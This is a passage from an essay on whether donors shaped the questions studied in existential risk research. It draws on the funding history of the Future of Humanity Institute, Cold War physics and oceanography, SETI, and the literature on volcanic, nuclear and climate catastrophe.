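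Real agencies are less independent than that, and when several share a project, each may expect another to pay. Keeling spent much of his career dealing with this problem. But the Scripps Institution of Oceanography considers that the most serious threat to his programme came in the early 1980s, when three agencies cooperated to put all carbon dioxide measurements under NOAA's control. The earlier lack of coordination had wasted much of his time, but it had also let him turn to another funder.

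Climate scientists could also share equipment with people who had other uses for it. Forecasters needed the observatory on Mauna Loa, factories bought the gas analysers, and the Navy wanted bases in Antarctica whether or not anyone measured carbon dioxide there. Keeling's budget had to cover only the small remaining cost. SETI researchers could sometimes borrow telescopes in the same way. Existential risk researchers mostly need salaries, which makes their work cheap, but no navy or weather service is already paying most of the cost for its own reasons.

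The data also protected the research. If the oceans had absorbed all the carbon dioxide from fuel, Keeling's measurements of the gas in the air would have stayed flat. Instead they rose, and over the following decades they closely matched a rule that 57 per cent of emissions stay in the air. Under that rule, burning enough fuel to emit 2 parts per million of carbon dioxide raises the concentration by about 1.1. A patron who disliked this result could pay someone to dispute its importance, but could not change the measurements while other laboratories were measuring the same gas.

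A government could still stop paying for the measurements, and nearly all of Keeling's later patrons depended on Congress for money. In 2013 his son Ralph, who had taken over the programme, had to ask the public on Twitter for money to pay salaries. More recently the Trump administration has proposed cuts to NOAA's climate research. Lavelle reports in *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring* that researchers in other countries now expect the United States to play a smaller part in the work Keeling began.

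## Whether money changed the questions asked

People who study existential risk research disagree about whether its donors mostly helped researchers pursue questions they already had, as Charles David Keeling's patrons did when they funded his carbon dioxide measurements. Huw Price's defence of borrowed prestige assumes that researchers already had their questions, while Cremer and Kemp think donors largely decided which questions the field took seriously.

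### Why a list of grants can't settle it

Suppose a foundation that worries about AI gives a philosopher £500,000 to study it. The foundation may have selected someone who had already worked on AI for ten years, or it may have steered her away from a book about volcanoes that she put aside to get the money. It publishes the same name, sum and topic either way, so those details don't show which happened. Asking her may not help, because after three years of reading about AI she may sincerely believe that she always meant to study it.

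A researcher's choices after a foundation stops funding her work on AI can help show whether money changed her questions. If she goes back to studying volcanoes, the money probably kept her on AI. If she looks for another funder for the same work, she probably wanted to do it anyway. If she took up AI years before anyone would pay for it, she can't have done so because of the grant, although she may have hoped for one.

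A donor can change what a field studies without steering any researcher. For example, a field might have ten institutes of four researchers, each institute studying a different danger, so that a tenth of the researchers study AI. If a donor then pays for the AI institute to grow to forty people, all of them already keen on the subject, 53 per cent of the field's 76 researchers will study AI, though nobody has changed subject.

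### FHI's income and its turn to AI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is a good case for testing whether money changed the questions asked, because Nick Bostrom directed it throughout while its funders changed. Sandberg gives enough sums and dates to compare its income with its work.

| Years | Main income | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–08 | Martin School (£1.3 million, spread over 2006–12); European Union | Ethics of human enhancement; a conference and a book on global catastrophes; a plan for copying a brain in software |
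| 2009–12 | Martin School | End of most enhancement work; early drafts of *Superintelligence*; first AI conference; first AI safety researchers |
| 2013–16 | Martin School (£1.2 million, 2012–14); Amlin (£0.9 million, 2013–16); Future of Life Institute ($1.8 million, 2015) | *Superintelligence* (2014); more AI conferences; risk models in insurance |
| 2017–18 | Open Philanthropy (£1.6 million, then £13.3 million) | AI governance; biosecurity; training for young researchers |

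According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, which James Martin's gift to Oxford had created. Another 20 per cent came from Amlin, a company that insures other insurers, and 20 per cent from private donors. Together these came to about £4.2 million, which seems to leave out grants from the European Union and the Future of Life Institute.

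Bostrom was interested in AI before he had an institute. In a paper he wrote in 1997, he predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. But AI was not at first a core part of the institute's research, and at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes it was one topic among several. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew too large and eventually became *Superintelligence*.

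In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk, and participants read an early manuscript of the book. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next, both to do technical research on AI safety.

All this happened at least two years before the Future of Life Institute's grants and at least four before Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to more than three times the £4.2 million, but they came too late to explain why Bostrom and his colleagues took up AI. Judging by the dates, Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, chose an institute that was already doing what it wanted. Sandberg's description of the foundation as "aligned with FHI's mission" supports this reading.

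Smaller, earlier gifts are harder to rule out as an influence. In 2011 the Martin School agreed to a second round of funding, for research on long-range technological change and its effects on society. That may have encouraged the turn to AI, or Bostrom may have won the money because the turn had already begun. The school does not seem to have insisted on any particular subject. Two researchers in the same programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, used their time to estimate what share of jobs machines could take over, and their figure of 47 per cent was widely quoted.

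Private donors gave £760,000 before 2016, but Sandberg doesn't name them or say what they hoped for. The institute had an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety before it opened its larger AI centres in 2016, so one donor may have been particularly interested in AI. If such a donor had approached Bostrom in 2009, the case for selection would be weaker. Bostrom's acquaintances at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already relied on private gifts, so he could have guessed that AI would attract money.

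Amlin provides the best evidence that funders steered the institute's researchers, who took up a problem the company brought them. Insurers all relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so a mistake in one model might hit the whole industry at once, much as shared mistakes had hit the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI's researchers produced a way of scoring this danger in 2015. A photograph from January 2014 shows a team of seven, including Sandberg and apparently Armstrong, whom the institute had hired to work on AI. Sandberg calls the research useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later passed it to another group at Oxford.

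Human enhancement is a more doubtful example of money changing the questions asked. The European Union probably paid for an interest the institute's researchers already had and made them spend more time on it than they would have chosen. In October 2005, before the EU project began, the institute was already promising on its website to study how technology might "change human beings", and Bostrom had been a transhumanist for years. The institute began to wind this work down in about 2010, after the project had ended, which suggests that the funding had some influence. Sandberg kept working on the ethics of neuroscience after most of his colleagues had moved on.

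More of the work that FHI's staff hadn't chosen was therefore for an insurer, and perhaps for a public funder, than for the technology donors whom Cremer and Kemp worry about. FHI had less money when it worked for these patrons, who wanted particular results. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money let researchers study subjects as remote as the limits on what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve.

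But Open Philanthropy did affect how much work the institute did on each subject. FHI's largest team, on AI governance, began work in 2017, the year of the foundation's first grant. Sandberg says the institute started it because even a technical solution to AI safety would be useless if nobody put it into practice. That is a good reason and may be the true one. Still, if the chapter that outgrew Bostrom's planned book in 2009 had been about a subject other than AI, it is hard to believe that anyone would have given his institute £13.3 million. He might have been just as free to choose his questions, but with a staff of about four rather than forty.

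### What military money did to physics

Historians have argued for decades about a much larger case, the military's support for American physics after 1945. Paul Forman published a long quantitative article on it in 1987, and Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, gave the main figures in a lecture. American funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years or so from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949 defence agencies supplied 96 per cent of it, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 to support civilian research, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 per cent.

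Forman thought this money had changed the character of physics. In Jouvenet's summary of the argument in *L'océan sous surveillance* (2022), physicists had set out to understand the laws of nature and ended up pursuing technical feats and gadgets. The historian Daniel Kevles disagreed, insisting that physicists had kept control of their own intellectual programme. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he writes that physics "flourished" under defence patronage and became more diverse. Particle physics grew along with the branches of electronics that the armed services could use directly.

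Particle physics is good evidence for Kevles. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the particle physicists' accelerators, and by the early 1950s physicists joked that somebody discovered a new particle every month. Few of those particles had any military use. Lasers don't fit neatly with either historian's account. Physics Today describes Benjamin Wilson's argument that a new field, nonlinear optics, grew out of the hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field studies how materials respond to very intense light. The military gave physicists a reason to study this, but their findings also contributed to basic physics.

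Forman and Kevles could both be right, because the budget grew so much. Suppose, for illustration, that physicists spent 90 per cent of their money on fundamental questions before the war and only 30 per cent afterwards. With 25 times as much money, they would still be spending more than eight times as much on fundamental questions. Whether the discipline seemed to have lost its way or to be flourishing would therefore depend on whether one looked at the share of money spent on those questions or the amount.

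Individual physicists did not always have to choose between working on devices and seeking fundamental understanding. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), an article in the history journal *Isis*, examines the papers of Marlan Scully, who worked on lasers and quantum optics, fields that Forman's supporters had treated as prime examples of distortion. Scully worked on military devices and on the foundations of physics at the same time, and each helped the other. One physicist's papers can't show how many of his colleagues did the same.

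It is hard to tell whether funding steered physics by looking at what happened when the patron changed, because the patron had also changed who the physicists were. According to Kaiser, the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined. Many of the new physicists had never worked for anyone but the military. They could honestly say they studied what interested them, but they had formed those interests in laboratories the military paid for. If donors keep paying for most of the training in existential risk, the same difficulty will arise there.

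Some historians think the argument has become too moral. Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, complains of tendentious claims about the state and the universities, and wants historians to connect post-war research with what scholars were doing before the war. Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, accepts that military money had pervasive and harmful effects, but points out that historians who start from the funding see only the subjects the military cared about and miss large parts of science. Similarly, a critic of existential risk research who starts with Open Philanthropy's grants will find a field devoted to AI, partly because the people who worked on other subjects appear in other records.

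### What the Navy wanted to know about the sea

Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian who trained as a geologist, has made the most detailed case that a patron can produce both knowledge and ignorance. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), she argues that the US Navy's money was "both enabling and constricting" for oceanographers. She used the archives of Scripps in California, Woods Hole in Massachusetts and Lamont in New York, the three institutions that dominated American oceanography during the Cold War.

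The Navy needed to find enemy submarines and hide its own. Sound travels differently through water of different temperatures and saltiness, so the Navy paid for expeditions to measure both. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* reports Oreskes's view that oceanographers came to see the sea as the Navy did, as a place where men, machines and sound travel. This was sometimes an advantage. The Navy's problems with sonar seem to have steered oceanographers to the thermocline, the layer in which water quickly gets colder with depth. Oreskes says almost everyone else had ignored it, and research on it led to an important model of how deep water circulates.

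The submersible *Alvin* illustrates both sides of Oreskes's argument. It could carry people into deep water, and the Navy wanted it mainly for rescue and salvage. In 1966 it took part in an 80-day search for a hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the Mediterranean after a mid-air collision and lay 870 metres down. Oreskes found that military missions came first, for about three years, and that scientists took over later, contrary to the popular story that scientists wanted *Alvin* to look for hot springs on the ocean floor. In the 1970s scientists used it to explore a ridge in the Atlantic west of the Azores, where they found a rugged, volcanically active landscape instead of the quiet seabed they had imagined. Scientists also discovered hot springs on the ocean floor, and around them animals in an ecosystem that lives on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

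In 1965 an American oceanographer proposed using the submersible *Alvin* to look for a giant squid in its natural surroundings, but the Navy refused. Forty years later a Japanese team made news around the world with the first such observation. Oreskes sees this as a small example of what oceanographers missed. They neglected marine life for decades while ecosystems in the sea were collapsing, and she thinks they could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s. Keeling was measuring carbon dioxide from Scripps throughout that period, but largely with money from agencies other than the Navy.

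A single refusal proves little, because no patron can pay for everything and a civilian agency might have turned down the squid research as well. The Navy's interest in a subject also doesn't mean that it dictated the research, since a scientist may freely choose a question whose answer is useful for submarines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* mostly praises Oreskes but says she writes too little about how the Navy saw the arrangement. Jouvenet finds the archival evidence largely persuasive but is slightly puzzled that she draws such broad conclusions from three institutions.

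Oreskes has better evidence than the squid example. She found that the Navy abandoned projects it no longer thought useful, even when scientists insisted on their intellectual value. Some oceanographers at Woods Hole also objected at the time. They distrusted the Navy's influence and feared that the institution was drifting away from basic research, so they rebelled against their managers in what people called the Palace Revolt. Like Cremer and Kemp later, they were criticizing a funder that paid their colleagues' salaries.

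The best test came when the Navy began reducing its support for oceanography in the 1970s. Many oceanographers needed other patrons, and some turned to climate change. This suggests that the Navy's priorities had kept them away from the subject, though concern about the climate had also grown by then. They kept using the Navy's methods, and proposed to send loud pulses of sound across whole oceans and time their arrival. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so if the pulses took less time to arrive over the years, that would show the sea was warming.

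Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. The oceanographers, who had worked for decades without needing to know much about marine life, were slow to take this seriously. Some dismissed their critics as scientifically illiterate, even when the critics were biologists. A Californian court ruled against the oceanographers. Their questions had changed with their patrons, but the old patron's influence remained in their instruments and in the gaps in their knowledge.

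Scientists' accounts of their own motives are a poor guide to whether money changed their questions. Oceanographers used to joke that they painted their projects blue, meaning they pretended their work had military uses so the Navy would pay for it. Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white afterwards, by leaving out the military purpose. In *Science on a Mission*, a review of her book, Watkins and Ohnesorge see a problem here for philosophers who want scientists to declare their values openly. If a dominant patron affects what scientists believe about their own reasons, even a sincere declaration may be wrong. FHI's former staff could be mistaken in the same way about their donors' influence. The dates of their conferences and appointments are safer evidence than anything they now say about their reasons.

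### The price of a change of subject

Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists propose their own topics for most of the research the agency pays for, but it sometimes invites applications on a topic it has chosen. Myers compared each invitation with scientists' earlier work, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer.

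Scientists mostly applied for funding when they were already doing something very similar. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that, among 1,000 scientists ranked by how closely their past work matched the invitation, the match had roughly 100 times as much effect on the top ten as on someone ranked about 200th. More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered far less than the match.

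In the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that the agency had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. He described a change of that size as qualitatively small. The estimate implies an increase from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million. The published abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", so the figure is best treated as rough. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

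If existential risk researchers behave like biomedical scientists, a donor who announces a prize or grant for work on AI will mostly hear from people who already work on AI. That suggests selection explains the field's shape. But biomedical scientists who change subjects can lose laboratories, equipment and years of specialised training, whereas FHI's researchers needed little equipment and prided themselves on moving between subjects. Amlin paid at most £300,000 a year for part of the time of seven of them, less than half of Myers's extra million dollars. The comparison is loose, since the seven also kept working on AI, but a poor institute full of generalists is probably much cheaper to redirect than a medical laboratory.

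The length of a grant matters as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants, with randomly varied features, would affect their research. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists often race each other mainly to get resources. Because the grants were hypothetical, researchers may behave differently with real money.

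Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. The survey suggests that such funding may not be enough. Because FHI's contracts were short, its researchers would still have had to think about who might employ them next, even if the institute had received a ten-year gift.

Neither study deals with people who have not yet chosen a specialism. A student of twenty-two has far less knowledge to abandon than a biologist of fifty, and may need only a scholarship and a few interesting colleagues to choose one danger over another. If switching is as expensive as Myers found, a donor who wants more research on AI will spend less by recruiting students than by persuading professors. Through fellowships and career advice, donors to AI safety may have had the most influence on people who had no earlier research to compare with their later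 work.

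## What the three fields left unstudied

Every field leaves most subjects unstudied, so a list of them proves little. A gap is a fault only if the subject mattered by the researchers' own standards and they still passed it over. Even then, donors may not be to blame. Researchers may have lacked data or the training to notice the subject, or left it to people who were already working on it. Direct evidence that donors caused a gap is rare because usually nobody proposes the missing research, though Naomi Oreskes did find a refused proposal to look for a giant squid.

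### How much of the sky SETI has searched

Astronomers have calculated how much of their search remains to be done. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar treated the radio signals that might be reaching Earth as a haystack with eight dimensions, and set limits on what to include. Three dimensions give the transmitter's position. The other five are the sensitivity a telescope needs to detect the signal, and the signal's frequency, bandwidth (the spread of frequencies it occupies), repetition rate and polarisation.

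| Property | Range included |
|---|---|
| Distance | Up to 10,000 parsecs, about 33,000 light years |
| Apparent power | 10¹³ watts, roughly that of the strongest planetary radar on Earth |
| Frequency | 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz |
| Bandwidth | Up to 20 megahertz |
| Repetition | From continuous to once a year |

A transmitter of power *P* at distance *r* delivers *P*/(4π*r*²) watts to each square metre at Earth, so the sensitivity needed to detect it grows as 4π*r*²/*P*. Summing this over shells of space of area 4π*r*², out to a distance *D*, gives 16π²*D*⁵/(5*P*). Multiplying by the ranges of frequency, bandwidth and repetition gives a total of about 6.4 × 10¹¹⁶, in units that mean little on their own. Wright and his colleagues did the same calculation for the large radio searches so far and found that together they had covered about 6 parts in 10¹⁸ of the haystack. That is the same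 fraction as 7,700 litres of water, a large hot tub, out of all the Earth's oceans. Jill Tarter and others had earlier compared the search to a drinking glass of water from the oceans.

The result depends heavily on the limits. The total grows with the fifth power of distance, so halving *D* would make the haystack 32 times smaller. But no reasonable choice of limits would make the search nearly complete, so the silence is weak evidence that nobody is transmitting. The incomplete search is also weak evidence of neglect, because SETI researchers always meant to search the rest but lacked the telescope time and money.

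Signals other than radio were more plausibly neglected. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for the waste heat of a civilisation that used most of its star's light. A year later Robert Schwartz and Charles Townes suggested looking for lasers. Both ideas came soon after Cocconi and Morrison's paper on microwaves, but American astronomers did little sustained searching for lasers until the 1990s.

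Radio had a head start for practical reasons. Frank Drake and his colleagues were radio astronomers with telescopes they could already use, while the first laser had worked only in 1960. A satellite made the first infrared map of the whole sky only in 1983. The founders' training probably mattered more for lasers than for heat. Project Cyclops, the 1971 NASA study, compared lasers with microwaves and favoured microwaves, and Townes later took part in Morrison's workshops, so the organisers had heard the case for lasers and decided against it. The donors who took over after 1993 inherited this preference.

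The gap in searches for heat narrowed mainly because of new data. In 2015 a team that included Wright checked about 100,000 galaxies for unusual heat and found no clear sign of a civilisation using a whole galaxy's starlight. The measurements came from a NASA satellite built for ordinary astronomy, and the John Templeton Foundation paid for the analysis.

### Counting the literature on existential risk

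Nobody can list every possible catastrophe, but researchers can count publications. Seth Baum (2011), a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, compiled a bibliography of the field with only 115 entries, including book reviews and popular articles.

CSER later tried a more systematic approach, The Existential Risk Research Assessment, or TERRA. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "end of civilization". Volunteers then read titles and abstracts and marked each publication as relevant or not. A relevant publication had to deal explicitly with a risk of about 10 million deaths or more, or with the end of humanity or civilisation. By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001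 publications, of which 2,313 had been marked relevant by at least one person.

The volunteers disagreed a good deal. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people had read, 1,722 were accepted by at least one reader, but only 628 by two or more. Agreement averaged 56 per cent for publications that anyone had accepted. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74 per cent, and above average for AI and climate change, but not for war and terrorism, geological disasters or the failure of ecosystems. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that some risks may define the field more than others, and warn against marginalising the rest.

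The bibliography might add to the problem. The team trained a neural network on the volunteers' decisions, and it now recommends new papers for people to assess. In a test on its most inclusive setting, it found 96 per cent of the relevant papers, but only about one in four of its recommendations was relevant. If volunteers are unsure whether a paper on volcanoes belongs to the field, the network's recommendations may reflect that uncertainty. People still make the final decision, and *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the bibliography as still growing.

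More recently, Jehn, Engler and colleagues mapped more of the literature in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped documents that cited the same sources, giving less weight to widely cited sources. They then discarded groups that used the search terms in other senses, such as papers on an illness as an existential risk to a patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten groups. The literature had grown from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

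About a quarter of each year's publications were on AI, with climate change close behind. Nuclear war had no cluster. The team found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse and no document that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk. These findings are useful, but the researchers aren't disinterested. Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Carla Zoe Cremer, co-wrote both mapping studies, and Open Philanthropy funded Florian Jehn, who led the second.

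Whether a quarter of the field's papers is too large a share for AI depends on the standard. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano. AI makes up about 60 per cent of his total of 1 in 6, so by that standard the field studies AI too little. His figures are personal judgements, and he made them at an institute that had turned to AI years before. But AI's share of papers alone doesn't show that the field neglects other risks by its own standards. United Nations documents reflect very different priorities. An earlier study that Jehn and colleagues cite found that 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards in those documents concerned nuclear war.

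### Who writes the papers

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 per cent of the publications in Jehn and colleagues' map. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a good deal, but few authors come from outside the rich countries. Many of the most prolific authors work or have worked at CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, Baum's institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could eat after a global catastrophe. Around 75 per cent of the authors are men, judging by their first names, as are the ten most prolific.

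The share of women among authors varies by subject. Men make up about 85 per cent of authors in research on food after a catastrophe, while research on pandemics and biotechnology comes closest to an even split. This suggests that existential risk research reflects the make-up of the disciplines it draws from, and philosophy and computing have long been mostly male. A donor who funds AI research because of AI's dangers therefore unintentionally funds more men.

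The imbalance's effect on which questions the field studies is harder to determine, because no study compares what men and women in the field choose to work on or examines what researchers in Lagos would study with CSER's budget. The effects of geography are clearer. Most of the organisations and conferences are in two countries, so people elsewhere find it hard to enter the field, and governments elsewhere have few specialists to consult.

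### Nuclear war and the foundations that left

The nuclear cluster is missing from the field's map partly because of the method. Scholars have studied nuclear war since 1945, long before anyone used the phrase "existential risk", and they have their own journals and sources. Jehn and colleagues could not detect work that never used their search terms, and they give recent simulations of the climate and harvests after a nuclear war as examples. Open Philanthropy, which critics accuse of favouring AI, funded some of this work with a grant of about $3 million to Rutgers University in 2017.

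Existential risk researchers had a good reason to leave nuclear war to others. Nuclear policy already had experienced scholars and large foundations behind it, so by effective altruists' standards it was not neglected. That reason weakened in 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced that it would end that funding. If neglect had been the main consideration, the newer donors should have started funding the field.

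In 2023 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $4 million to ten groups studying the effects of nuclear war. By then Open Philanthropy had given many times as much for work on AI. A donor who accepts Ord's estimates could defend the difference, since Ord thinks AI is a hundred times more dangerous than nuclear war. For such donors, that estimate explains the difference in funding better than neglectedness does. Nobody can check the estimate, so accepting it is in a sense a matter of taste.

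Lack of data is a poor explanation here. Nobody has observed a large nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, but physicists at least know how much heat a warhead gives off and how cities burn.

### Volcanoes

The case for studying large eruptions is strong if the aim is to prevent global catastrophes. The volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in *Nature* in 2022 that an eruption of magnitude 7 or more has about a one in six chance of happening this century. The last was Tambora in 1815, which cooled the planet and ruined harvests as far away as Europe and North America. They complained that governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on defence against asteroids, though an asteroid strike is far less likely, and had nothing comparable for volcanoes.

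The case is much weaker if the aim is to prevent extinction. Our species has survived for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000, it would be about 14 per cent. The argument isn't conclusive, because only survivors can make it, but it persuaded many researchers that people create the larger dangers. The lack of research on volcanoes is therefore a gap to someone who studies global catastrophic risk, but hardly one to a strict longtermist. Since the field uses both terms, people who hold either view can claim to apply its standards.

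New researchers did more than new funders to narrow the gap. In 2021 Mani, who works at CSER, and her colleagues showed that even moderate eruptions could cause worldwide damage if they struck places where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other vital networks meet. The engineer David Denkenberger began another line of research by asking how to feed everyone if ash or soot blocked the sun. Jehn and colleagues trace a cluster of research back to two 2015 papers he co-wrote. Scholars in that cluster have since studied food from leaves and microbes, islands that might serve as refuges, and ways to prevent an eruption. A small group still writes most of the papers, so the subject could shrink again if a few people left.

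The eruption of an underwater volcano in Tonga in January 2022 also helped. It was violent enough to cut the country's communications, and Cassidy and Mani treated it as a near miss. COVID-19 had already shown how quickly events can redirect researchers. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster stayed level or fell.

### The people and governments behind the danger

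Most of the dangers that worry the field come from decisions by governments, companies and armed forces, so why they take such risks is an important question by the field's own standards. Yet Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that existing research typically concentrated on single "knock out" events and their direct consequences, and warned that focusing too strongly on some risks might blind researchers to others. Jehn and colleagues report that the share of documents on governance has since fallen. They mention some exceptions, including a study of populism as a cause of worse decisions. Their search also missed Torres's papers on who might want to cause a catastrophe, and a BBC article by Kemp on the "agents of doom" who build dangerous technology.

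Donors from the technology industry might dislike research that blames technology companies, but the timing and subjects of the research that was done suggest that this does not fully explain what went unstudied. Even with Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, the Future of Humanity Institute could study rivalry between states and companies, as long as the rivalry was over AI. Researchers who wanted to compare the politics of AI with those of oil or nuclear weapons had no equally obvious funder.

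The founders' disciplines probably mattered too. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists tend to start with a hazard and calculate what it could do. A political scientist might start with an arms company or a ministry, and could have done that work in an established discipline instead of joining a new one. Nobody has worked out how much each of these explanations contributed, because that would require finding political scientists whom the institutes turned away.

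### The worst that climate change could do

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022), by eleven researchers including several leading climate scientists, accused climate science of neglecting the possibility that warming might lead to worldwide collapse or extinction, which it called "dangerously underexplored". The subject was important by the field's own standards, because a conference in Toronto had declared as early as 1988 that the ultimate consequences of warming could be second only to those of global nuclear war.

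Their evidence came partly from text searches of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The reports gave warming of 3°C or more less coverage than its likelihood justified, and their emphasis had moved over time towards 2°C and below. None of the panel's fourteen special reports had been about catastrophic climate change. Yet one study put the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the four largest maize-producing regions at 7 per cent with 2°C of warming and 86 per cent with 4°C.

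Kemp and colleagues think researchers concentrated on modest warming because governments had adopted targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, complicated chains of events are hard to study, and climate scientists dislike sounding alarmist. The IPCC's need for consensus strengthens this caution. Kemp and colleagues don't blame donors. They propose studying extreme states of the planet, routes to mass death, the weak points of societies, and how all these combine with other dangers.

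The sharpest reply came from Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, who argued in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already study the worst cases too much. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on the effects of warming, and roughly half were of the most extreme scenarios, which they say most people now consider implausible. A more likely path would lead to between 2.1 and 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and most countries would probably still be much richer than today. They also warned that fear of catastrophe has led governments to do terrible things, such as forcing women to have abortions after predictions of overpopulation.

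In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. They seem to be right. A scientist can use the highest emissions scenario to estimate wheat yields in 2100 without asking whether a famine would start a war. Both counts can therefore be accurate, because climate researchers often assume extreme emissions but seldom follow the consequences as far as the collapse of a society.

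Another of their arguments is less convincing. They describe five layers where things might go wrong: emissions, the planet's response, the direct effects, the fragility of societies, and what people do about it. If each layer has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. But this assumes that failure in any single layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five had to fail, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion. The true probability is presumably somewhere between, and finding out where is a good reason to do the research they want.

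Other critics accepted the need for research but objected to the approach. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) worried that the approach would make people feel hopeless, and wanted communities to take part in finding solutions. Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher, pointed to decades of earlier work on extreme risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Kelman* that the subject had deep roots but said that few earlier scholars had considered human extinction. Even in the existential risk literature, the climate cluster of the later map contains only two documents on what an existential risk from climate change would be.

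Two of the eleven who drew attention to the gap came from existential risk research, where they worked at CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute. The gap has not closed, and the IPCC chose cities for the only special report in its current cycle.

### Why the physics came before the people

Climate scientists also spent decades learning how much the planet would warm before many of them studied what warming would do to people. They knew these effects mattered, as Epstein's 1954 remark about civilisation shows. But their patrons mostly needed physics and chemistry, and most of the researchers those patrons paid had trained in those subjects.

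Social scientists also had good reason to wait for estimates of the warming. An economist in 1960 could not have estimated the damage to harvests without knowing whether to expect half a degree of warming or five. That reason largely disappeared in 1979, when Charney's panel settled on a range. In April of that year, David Slade's carbon dioxide programme supported a workshop in Annapolis, Maryland, on the consequences of warming for society, which social scientists attended. When the Reagan administration cut the programme, it ended one of the first serious attempts to study those consequences.

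Economists and other social scientists entered the subject in large numbers later, especially after governments began negotiating over emissions and needed to know what cuts would cost. But they received far less funding than natural scientists. *The misallocation of climate research funding* (Overland and Sovacool, 2020) examined 4.3 million research grants from around the world and found that, between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received nearly nine times as much money for climate research as the social sciences (770 per cent more).

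Comparing funding exaggerates the difference, because a satellite or a supercomputer costs far more than a survey. But counting papers also shows a gap, even in medicine, which studies people. According to a review that Kemp and colleagues cite, only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health, about 9 per cent, discussed the more extreme health effects or the wider crises that might follow, such as famine, mass migration and war.

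## Whether crossing disciplines gave the field a home

The founders of the existential risk centres told donors and university leaders that no single discipline could handle the subject. They won money and eminent supporters with this argument, but universities mostly leave appointments, promotions and teaching to departments. A vice-chancellor can welcome a new centre, and a donor can pay for it, without any department agreeing to give one of the centre's researchers a permanent job.

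Senior supporters risk little under this arrangement. Martin Rees was a famous cosmologist before he helped to found CSER, and would have remained one if it had failed. A younger researcher who spends six years on how a volcanic eruption might interrupt shipping and raise food prices risks more. Geology and economics departments will each want papers in their own field's journals, and may consider half of the work irrelevant. The researcher's best hope of another job may be at a similar centre, and there are very few of them.

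The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also struggled to find people who crossed disciplines. Sandberg recalls that many applicants seemed too focused on narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their research with anyone else's. FHI set up its programme for young researchers to remedy this, but training them did not create departments that would employ them afterwards.

### What the centres called their work

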